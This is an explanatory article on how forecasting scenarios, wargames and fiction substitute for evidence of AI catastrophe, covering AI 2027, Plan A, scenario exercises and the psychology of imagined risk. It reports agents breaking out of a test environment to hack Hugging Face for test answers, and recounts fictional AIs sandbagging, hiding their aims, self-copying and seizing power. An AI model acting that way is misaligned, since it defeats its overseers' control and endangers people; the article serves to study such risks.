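# Scenarios, exercises and films as stand-ins for evidence of AI catastrophe

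## Why warnings about AI catastrophe rely on imagined events

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause human extinction or permanently take control away from humans. None has happened, but some of the people who build AI systems think one could come within years. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nautilus, in *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*, collected several replies in which others in the field gave their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist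 of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at about 50%.

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research that underlies modern AI, says 50%, and Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, quotes his reason: "I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". Nobody can count AI catastrophes the way an insurer counts past house fires, so people who warn of one have to describe it, usually in a story about the future.

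### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Campaigners against nuclear weapons could cite real destruction from August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed tens of thousands of people at once. That November J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bombs, told a conference that he and his colleagues had made "a most terrible weapon" (quoted by Cho in *AI’s dangerous rush is already raising alarms*). His listeners did not have to imagine what he meant. *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that by the start of the Cold War nobody was confused about what these weapons could do, and asks whether so vivid an example helped to prevent a nuclear war. That is hard to establish, because fear of retaliation would have restrained governments anyway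 and there has been only one Cold War to learn from.

Hiroshima was a demonstration event, a real disaster that shows the public that a danger exists. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), by the think tank Chatham House, gives two examples from other fields. After the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, governments agreed binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, they made banks hold more capital. Experts had long understood both risks, but according to Chatham House, governments acted only once a tangible failure had made inaction look unacceptable.

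Some people expect AI to follow the same course as atomic weapons. In *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat*, a Denver7 reporter remarked that the world had not fully reckoned with atomic weapons until somebody used them, and asked whether AI needs such a moment too. Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at Metropolitan State University of Denver, answered "Probably" and said he hoped it would not cost thousands or millions of lives.

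The history of nuclear weapons is only partly an example of waiting for disaster before acting. The US government spent years and a great deal of money on the atomic bomb because physicists calculated that it would work, before anyone had seen one explode. So officials can act on an argument about something that has never happened, though in this case they acted by building the weapon.

### What a demonstration event supplies

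A disaster like Hiroshima does four separate things that are easy to confuse. It proves that the harm is possible, shows people what the harm is like, and gives some information about how often or how easily it happens. It also establishes a fact that everyone, including the campaigners' opponents, has to accept.

A single case is enough to prove that something is possible. On 16 July 1945 Oppenheimer's laboratory exploded a test device in the New Mexico desert, demonstrating the power of the bomb, which until then had been theoretical. Only a small circle knew this at first, and the rest of the world learned it three weeks later.

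People tend to remember Hiroshima as proving more than it did. It showed that one bomb can destroy a city, but not that a large nuclear war could end civilisation. Much of the case for that further claim rests on nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, which scientists know only from models. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compared the danger from AI to nuclear winter rather than to nuclear war, and called the usual comparison with the sudden effects of an attack "misleadingly simple". If the comparison with nuclear winter holds, the gap between the two fields is narrower than the example of Hiroshima implies, because the worst nuclear outcome is also imagined. Still, people who describe an AI catastrophe have had much less to start from than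 those who describe nuclear winter, who can extrapolate from cities that really burned.

Knowing that a harm can occur is different from knowing what it is like. In Hiroshima the flash left a person's shadow on stone steps, and a LessWrong essayist thought that seeing it was enough to remind anyone of the danger. A death toll does not have the same effect. With AI, people do not even agree on what form a serious crisis would take. Chatham House suggests financial markets frozen by cascading failures, autonomous weapons that cross a red line, or a model failure that exposes how little control people really had. These have little in common, and all of them stop well short of extinction. Someone who tries to picture extinction has only what other people have written or filmed, and psychologists have tested how much such vivid descriptions make an unseen risk feel closer.

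A single disaster tells us little about how often such disasters happen. Hiroshima showed that one aircraft with one bomb could destroy a city, but not how likely a nuclear war was in any given year. An absence of disasters can tell us almost as little. If a disaster had a 26% chance of happening each year, ten years would still pass without one about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). A decade without an AI catastrophe therefore rules out only very high yearly risks, and only for systems like those of that decade, while the systems people worry about are more capable and do not exist yet. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) calls its own forecasting task "impossible" and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war, except that AI departs even further from past cases.

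The research group AI Impacts has collected the terms that writers on AI risk use for warning events. One of them, "fire alarm", describes an event's social effect. A fire alarm creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable", whether or not the event behind it did much harm. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something and also knows that the others know it, so nobody risks looking foolish by acting first. The collection also includes "trigger event", a term from the theory of protest for a highly publicised shock that vividly reveals a social problem to the public.

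Even a real disaster can fail to produce lasting international institutions and agreements. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official figures, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. Yet Chatham House says the pandemic produced few or no lasting arrangements of this kind, because people disputed its origin, treated expertise as partisan and blamed particular countries. The financial crisis, by contrast, hit all the major economies at once, through a mechanism that specialists understood, and central banks and finance ministries were already there to respond. The effect of each shock depended a good deal on the arrangements already in place.

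A smaller case came in November 2026, when failures hit Microsoft, several US banks, Apple and United Airlines within about a week, and air traffic control problems grounded all flights in the United States for some hours. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a report that bank executives and the National Security Agency had told Congress that AI was an indirect cause, because it was finding so many security flaws that organisations rushed out software patches, which overwhelmed their systems. The secretary of homeland security said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack. In Sunnucks's *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*, a cybersecurity specialist said that such early denials damage trust because officials usually make them before the investigation is over. Millions of people could see the disruption,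 but they had no agreed account of whether AI was to blame, so neither side of the argument gained a fact that the other had to accept.

The historian Garton Ash fears that even an "AI Hiroshima" would not bring governments together, because companies are competing commercially and the United States and China are competing geopolitically. Who holds the technology also matters. The governments that drew lessons from Hiroshima controlled the bomb themselves, but in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

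### The incidents of 2026

Real but limited incidents occurred in 2026. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in an environment it believed was sealed. The agents found a way to message one another, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI noticed on 19 July. Outside investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, and OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It was not a catastrophe, because the harm stayed inside computer systems and the loss of control was temporary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who regards such events as a significant loss of control, said they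 were so far "occurring in cyberspace" but thought they could easily reach financial markets, the Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*.

There have been many smaller incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a news report that put the total in the tens of thousands, most of them not known to have caused harm in the real world. These figures begin to show how often minor incidents happen, though they depend on what people notice and report. Nobody knows how often minor incidents turn into grave ones, or whether they do.

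Hinton told Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, that AI could set off a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. Mediafax, in *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, reported from the same interview that he compared the summer's incidents to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the one he expects to Chernobyl. He said society could recover from it and that it would make people pay attention. It may, but a sceptic could just as fairly take the recovery as evidence that people recover from disasters. The incident would prove that AI can do great damage, but leave open the warnings' central claim that an AI system could do damage nobody can reverse.

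### Stories in place of the event

An actual AI catastrophe would come too late to serve as a warning, since extinction would leave nobody to persuade and a permanent loss of control would leave nobody able to act. Any persuasion beforehand therefore has to rely on stories. A story might make a harm easy to picture without proving it possible, or expose a step in an argument that people had overlooked. It is less clear how an invented event could show how often such a harm would occur, or oblige an opponent to accept the conclusion when they can say the author made it up.

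Stories about AI catastrophe come in three kinds, which differ in what their makers claim for them. A forecasting scenario, such as *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a dated, step-by-step account of the future offered as a serious estimate of what could happen. In a scenario exercise, people play governments, companies or AIs and act out a crisis move by move. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises. The third kind is fiction, which is not offered as a forecast. An example is the film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors.

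One drawback of using scenarios, exercises or films is that people who already doubt the danger can dismiss the warning as science fiction, and a serious scenario loses credibility because it resembles a film. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called the catastrophic scenarios irresponsible and without a basis in science, and President Trump called the warnings a hoax, as the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт reported in *Зловещо предупреждение за изкуствения интелект стресна света*. Hopeful stories meet the same response. When Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a temporary pause in the most advanced AI research, a Semafor columnist who was sympathetic to much of it wrote that it read "a bit like a fairy tale".

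The other drawback is that a scenario ties the whole risk to one path or date. A story needs particulars, such as a year, a leading company and an order of events, and any of these may turn out wrong while the danger remains. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings". It explained that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Their median years, by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, a reader who remembers only the title will think the forecast failed.

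## Forecasting scenarios, scenario exercises and fiction: how each is made and what it claims

A wrong date counts against a story only if its makers presented the date as a prediction. The nuclear war in *The Terminator* never happened, but that isn't a flaw in the film, which was made as fiction. A forecaster who names a year should be judged on whether the date was right.

When forecasters call a scenario a serious estimate, they are claiming only that each step could follow from the one before and that the dates are reasonable guesses. They don't have to think the whole sequence is likely, because a long and detailed sequence will almost certainly go wrong somewhere.

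In a scenario exercise, the organisers write only the opening situation and the rules. The rest comes from the players' decisions and an umpire's rulings on them. The organisers may claim that people in such positions tend to act in certain ways, or that taking part improves a player's judgement, but they do not claim that the events of any one session will happen.

A novelist may consult scientists and try to be plausible, but she chooses events to suit the story, and an expert who shows that one of them is impossible has not refuted her. Forecasting scenarios, scenario exercises and fiction can all have characters, suspense and technical detail, so readers have to tell them apart by what the makers claim and how they decided what would happen next.

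### The making of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025, and four people worked out its content. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research institute. Thomas Larsen had founded an advocacy group for AI safety, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. A fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote their material to make it more engaging. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo founded to do this work, is funded mostly by a charitable fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and one large individual donor.

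Kokotajlo and colleagues began with the present day and asked what would happen next. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and carried on until they reached an ending, without aiming for a particular one. Then they threw the draft away and started again, and they say they did this many times before they had a version they found plausible. This method makes the writers explain how each situation arises from the last, which a bare prediction such as "superintelligence by 2030" does not. But a doubtful early step affects everything after it, and redrafting will not expose a mistaken belief that all the writers share.

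Outsiders gave them some protection against that. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that more than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. That count and their figure of about 25 exercises are approximate. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page mentions both "more than a dozen" and over 30 exercises, and puts the reviewers in the hundreds. The named reviewers include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about claims that AGI is near. Those listed gave feedback but did not necessarily agree with the scenario. A separate company, FutureSearch, produced its own forecasts of AI timelines and company revenue.

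CFG, a European think tank, developed its AI scenarios more formally. It began with a systematic procedure, then refined the drafts in structured feedback sessions with an independent group of experts. It also took informal advice from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, so agreement between two such scenarios is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Where the numbers come from

The leading company in the story, OpenBrain, is fictional, as is its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and his co-authors invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real firm, and assumed that its competitors were three to nine months behind. One result is that nobody can check whether the scenario is right about which company leads.

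The most important number in the story is what the team calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, which the team takes to be about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, which AI researchers cannot speed up in the same way, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole only about five times faster. The table shows the multiplier over the course of the story.

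| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Multiplier | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | AI automates routine coding |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Every researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | 10 | Most human researchers have nothing useful to add |
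| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Each copy is better at AI research than any person |

*AI 2027* calculated its date of March 2027 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading company, and faster and more cheaply. The calculation uses a measure by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a set rate of success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI 2027* started with a horizon of 30 minutes that doubled in four months, and assumed that every further doubling would be 15% easier. It put the horizon needed for a superhuman coder at a little over a year. The calculation appears in the copy of the scenario's first half that a user named Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission.

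Going from 30-minute tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about 12 doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the last, the 12 take about 23 months (4 × (1 − 0.85^12) ÷ 0.15), which leads from the spring of 2025 to early 2027. At a steady four months each, they would take 48 months and lead to 2029. The assumption that the doublings speed up therefore shortens the forecast by about two years. The team assumed this because, for people, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two, and because AI would by then be helping with the research. The measurements could not yet confirm these arguments.

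The next dates follow from a similar calculation. The team guessed that human researchers alone would need about three and a half years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that beats people at every part of AI research. They then assumed that AI help would make this work 5 times faster at the beginning and 25 times faster at the end, which cuts the time to about four months. In the story it takes five, from March to August 2027.

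The ranges behind these figures are very wide. The team thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* cites two of Lifland's 80% ranges, which run from two weeks to 18 months for one skill that a superhuman coder would need, and from one month to four years for making the system cheap and fast enough. A story can give only one value from each range, so readers who don't open the supporting documents won't see how wide the ranges are.

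The reviewer also disputed the multiplier. AI companies already have more ideas than they can test, because each experiment takes up scarce chips for days or weeks. He therefore expected that a huge supply of excellent coders would mostly wait for experiments to finish. He guessed that research would go somewhere between 20% faster and three times faster, while the team assumed five times faster. If he is right, the scenario could be wrong about everything it predicts for the rest of the year, even if its forecast about the coders is correct.

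Other numbers have much less support. By July 2027 OpenBrain's approval rating is minus 35%, and by October, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Nobody could derive such figures, but they make the story feel like reporting. In *Footnotes*, the AI Futures Project says it was not confident about one such detail, the type of contract between OpenBrain and the Department of Defense, and "chose something specific for the sake of concreteness". The main text presents calculated dates and illustrative details in the same way.

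### Two endings and one aim

In the story, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and the United States and China are soon in an AI race. OpenBrain trains each new system to succeed at difficult tasks and to follow written principles, including honesty. But its staff can check honesty only on questions whose answers they already know, so the training mostly rewards success. Agent-4 develops its own aims and secretly holds back on research that might expose them. The company notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been underperforming on purpose. In October a memo about this leaks to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

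In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control, although optimism is high at the time. During 2028, the American and Chinese AIs persuade both governments to build robot factories and new weapons. In 2029, the two sides sign a peace deal that hands power to a joint AI, which is loyal only to the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, it releases biological weapons in major cities, and nearly everyone dies.

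In the "slowdown" ending, two committee members switch sides and the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. Its replacement reasons in English that people can read, which makes it safer but slower. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to transfer most of the computing power of five competing companies to OpenBrain. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that if the AI is successfully aligned, power ends up with a few dozen technology executives and officials at most, which he thought could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

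The two endings have slightly different standing. The team reached the first by asking what would happen next, and wrote the second afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome. The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that the second was harder to write because they were trying to get a good result from a difficult starting point. They still consider it plausible, as far as they can judge, but they chose where it would end.

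"Our goal is predictive accuracy," Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, adding that the scenario is not a recommendation. In a footnote, they denied hoping to bring the events about by predicting them. Before publication, the AI Futures Project had also warned that any forecast this specific "will inevitably be inaccurate". These statements are compatible, because a forecaster can aim for accuracy while expecting to get details wrong. The group also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, which people don't usually do when they only want to tell a story.

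According to Alexander, by publication Kokotajlo's median year for the rapid, AI-driven acceleration at the centre of the story had moved from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had even later medians. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and also, Alexander admitted, because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested that readers think of *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that the team saw about a four in five chance of slower progress. Publishing such a scenario is reasonable, but someone who reads on the website that it is the team's "best guess" will probably not realise that the team expected slower progress.

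### A recommendation in the form of a story

The group presented its next long scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), this time as a recommendation and not a prediction. They announced it on 9 July 2026 after about a year's work. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 if governments follow the recommended course, called Plan A. Without it, the group expected superintelligence in 2030. In the story, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

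On the website of *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt the plan but does not expect them to. It presents what happens after adoption as a prediction. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the split a little differently in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He says America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably and tries to cheat when that would benefit it. The writers therefore had to find reasons for China to sign. They settled on its own fear of losing control of AI and its position in the race, since it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

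The group calls the reasoning behind this format "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a proposed policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. They think most AI policies fail the test, because the writer finds that success is hard to describe or that the policy has side effects its supporters never mentioned. For example, a law might make AI companies pay for any harm their systems cause. In a story where an AI seizes power, no court is left to collect the money, so the law helps only if the threat of paying made companies more careful beforehand. Someone whose main fear is criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which the courts still work and the law does some good. The result depends on the scenario as well as the policy, though the two people will at least find out what they disagree about.

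Writing Plan A as a scenario raised a question that a one-page treaty proposal probably would not have. The deal depends on the two countries finding each other's AI chips and moving them to data centres that both can inspect. This looks feasible because very few companies design such chips, very few factories make them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Plan A estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips. But the story assumes that each side cheats as much as it can, so the group had to ask what China could do with the other 1.5%. They calculated that training a decisive military AI on the hidden chips would take more than ten years. The two countries would therefore have a decade or two to get whatever they want from the delay.

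Kokotajlo's group also explains why people seldom do this. Scrutinising one's own policy brings up awkward problems, and scrutinising a rival's takes a lot of work for little gain. A further difficulty with Plan A is that the people who favour the policy also wrote the story in which it works, so they could make a weak plan succeed by choosing convenient assumptions, perhaps without noticing. One reader who commented on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues admired the detail but thought the politics rested on unlisted assumptions. The detail at least let him see that one case was missing, in which the US government simply takes over the AI companies, a move he thought voters might well reward. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* had included something close to that.

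### How a scenario exercise runs

Scenario exercises take their format from military wargames. The organisers describe the opening situation and give each player or team a role. In each round the teams confer, negotiate with one another, and announce what they will do. An umpire, usually one of the organisers, decides what happens as a result and describes the new situation, and the next round starts from there. In the debrief at the end, the players drop their roles and discuss what they did and why.

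The AI Futures Project's version takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It opens in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments would then start to consider extreme moves, which players can explore better than a writer can. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staff and journalists. Most sessions end with the development of superintelligence. Every session has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war.

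Some of these results reflect the set-up more than the world. If a game opens with AI that already codes better than any person, it is not surprising that most sessions reach superintelligence, particularly when the umpires believe that such AI leads to it. The exercises also cannot independently support the scenario's date. Before *AI 2027* came out, the AI Futures Project described its exercise as one in which AGI arrives in 2027, so the date was an input. The players' choices are better evidence, because the organisers did not script whether a president would hand control to a company or bomb a data centre, and a move that none of them had considered could change the story they were writing.

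Intelligence Rising is an older game with a broader scope. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed it so that decision-makers could test their assumptions about how AI might develop, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. It now has five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game typically has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States.

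The designers reported that many games followed a similar pattern. The companies usually raced each other and told governments how much they cared about safety, but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. Misinformation and bias caused trouble long before any AI became that powerful. Otherwise, the games varied widely.

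It is debatable how much we can learn about real companies from that pattern. Players don't risk losing a job or going to prison, and they know the game will be over by the evening, so they may gamble more than a real executive or minister would. But nobody told them to neglect safety. They did so when they had a rival and a limited budget, as real companies do.

RAND's "Day After" games have a narrower purpose. Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the meeting and presents an emergency that also suggests much more powerful AI is coming. The participants work out what the emergency means for national security, discuss options their staff have drafted, and agree on what to recommend to the President. RAND has published results from four runs of one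 such scenario. Each game shows which options a group would recommend at a single moment, but not how the crisis would end.

Organisers also value these sessions for their effect on players, but the evidence for that effect is thin. The AI Futures Project says that the exercise has helped its own thinking and that many participants have found the same. For Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of the facilitators who run the games. Facilitators are well placed to describe what players did and said. To find out whether playing changed anybody's mind, researchers would have to ask players the same questions before the game, just after it and some weeks later, and compare their answers with those of similar people who had spent the four hours reading a briefing. Without such a comparison, favourable comments from participants are weak evidence, since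 people who volunteer to act out an AI crisis are probably already interested in the subject.

### Hard cases

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post from August 2021, describes the next five years of AI one year at a time. He wrote it alone, with much less work than went into *AI 2027*, and it contains no catastrophe. It still counts as a forecasting scenario because he dated the events and meant them as predictions. He had planned to continue to AGI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

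Because he made that claim, other people could check the post against what happened. Kokotajlo and colleagues list among its successes AI that reasons step by step in text, broad American controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million, all of which he predicted more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, also lists some misses. The export controls came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, an AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and a predicted wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. Both lists come from people who later worked on *AI 2027* and so have an interest in the result. However, the reviewer in Inference Magazine, who was otherwise critical, also called the post shockingly accurate.

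The same reviewer thought *AI 2027* could be read as a forecast or as speculative fiction that tries to win the reader over to the beliefs of people in the AI industry. He recommended reading it both ways, but the story struck him as a rationalisation worked out backwards from an ending in which AI takes over. Kokotajlo's team says it worked forwards. Outsiders can't verify that, but they can check the dates and calculations, so *AI 2027* is a forecasting scenario by the definition. If the reviewer is right about how the team arrived at the story, it would be a biased forecast rather than fiction.

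The story of Sable is harder to classify. It is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which hides its aims, copies itself outside the company, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. By the end, humanity has died out. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer these events as a forecast. They compare the problem to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where a player can be confident of losing without knowing which moves the opponent will use to win.

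The path in Yudkowsky and Soares's story is fiction, but the ending is a serious prediction about what follows if somebody builds such a machine. Plan A also mixes events its authors vouch for with events they do not, so it makes sense to apply the definitions to each claim in these works separately. A critic who shows that Sable could not have escaped in the way described has found a flaw in the story, but Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a cleverer system would find another way. That protects their argument from any single mistake in the plot. It also means that the plot adds little support to the argument, because they would have predicted the same ending even if the plot had been quite different.

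Films by campaigners raise the same problem, with less text to explain them. *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film by opponents of autonomous weapons, shows attacks by swarms of tiny killer drones. The characters and attacks are invented, but the campaigners do claim that somebody could soon build the weapons, and engineers can dispute that factual claim. Someone who sees a clip of the attacks without their explanation cannot tell which parts the campaigners would defend.

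## How a story makes an unseen harm feel close

*Slaughterbots* may leave viewers more worried about drones even if they cannot tell which parts of the film the campaigners would defend. Psychologists have three main explanations for how an invented event can have this effect. People may judge an event more likely because they find it easy to picture. They may become so absorbed in a story that they stop arguing with it. Or the story may connect a remote danger to their own lives.

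Feeling that a danger is close, judging that it is likely and supporting action against it are separate outcomes. Someone who has just watched *Jaws* may be afraid to swim and still know that shark attacks are rare, and a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. Most experiments measured only one or two of these outcomes, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

### Ease of imagining

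In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often estimate how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a rule of thumb they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by proposing that words starting with a letter such as K come to mind far more easily than words with that letter in third place.

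Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember or imagine than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency, such as news coverage, makes an example easy to bring to mind. *The Availability Heuristic*, a textbook chapter by Kitzmann and Mistele, describes a survey in which 80% of people thought accidents killed more people than strokes, although strokes kill about twice as many.

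If an event has never happened, people have no examples to remember and must imagine one. Tversky and Kahneman thought people then judge how likely the event is by how easily they can imagine it. To estimate the chance that a politician will lose an election, for instance, a person may try to think of ways he could lose support. Judging this way can also make people too calm. Kitzmann and Mistele quote Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that managers seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses they had to worry about. People who think about AI this way will not worry about much beyond the incidents of 2026, and a story is one of the few ways to help them imagine something worse.

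Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to change people's predictions about it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than the other group did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted.

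Carroll also asked some of the students to explain how the imagined event had come about. They made the same predictions as the students who only imagined it, although earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people work out causes for it. This result should worry anyone who writes forecasting scenarios. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put most of their effort into showing why each step follows from the last, but a reader might believe the story just because it is easy to picture, without weighing any of the steps.

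The students in Carroll's experiments could easily imagine a candidate's victory. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested what happens when imagining is hard. They told students about a disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. Some students received a list of familiar symptoms, such as headaches, and others a list of symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined the familiar ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the obscure ones thought they were less likely to.

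An AI catastrophe is probably more like the obscure disease. Yudkowsky and Soares use their chess comparison to ask readers to believe in a defeat that nobody can picture in advance, and some will take their difficulty picturing it as a sign that it will not happen. The story of Sable gives those readers something to picture.

Asking people for more examples of something can make them less convinced of it. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Most people struggle to find more than about eight. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, even though they had recalled more examples. Someone who is asked for a dozen ways AI could kill everyone and gives up after four might likewise conclude that the danger is small.

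How easily people can imagine something can also affect how they use a probability they have already been given. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, an article in Psychological Science, reports two experiments in which mock jurors considered defendants who claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. The jurors took the claim more seriously if they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

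All these studies concern judgements of likelihood, mostly of ordinary events. Imagining can also affect behaviour. Sherman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. But a subscription costs little and has an obvious benefit, while a treaty to slow down AI research would require much more of people.

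### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied the state of being caught up in a story, which they called transportation. A transported reader gives the story full attention, pictures its events and reacts to them emotionally. Green and Brock expected such a reader to lose touch for a while with facts that contradict the story, and so to argue with it less. They measured transportation with a 15-item questionnaire covering, for example, how easily readers could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered.

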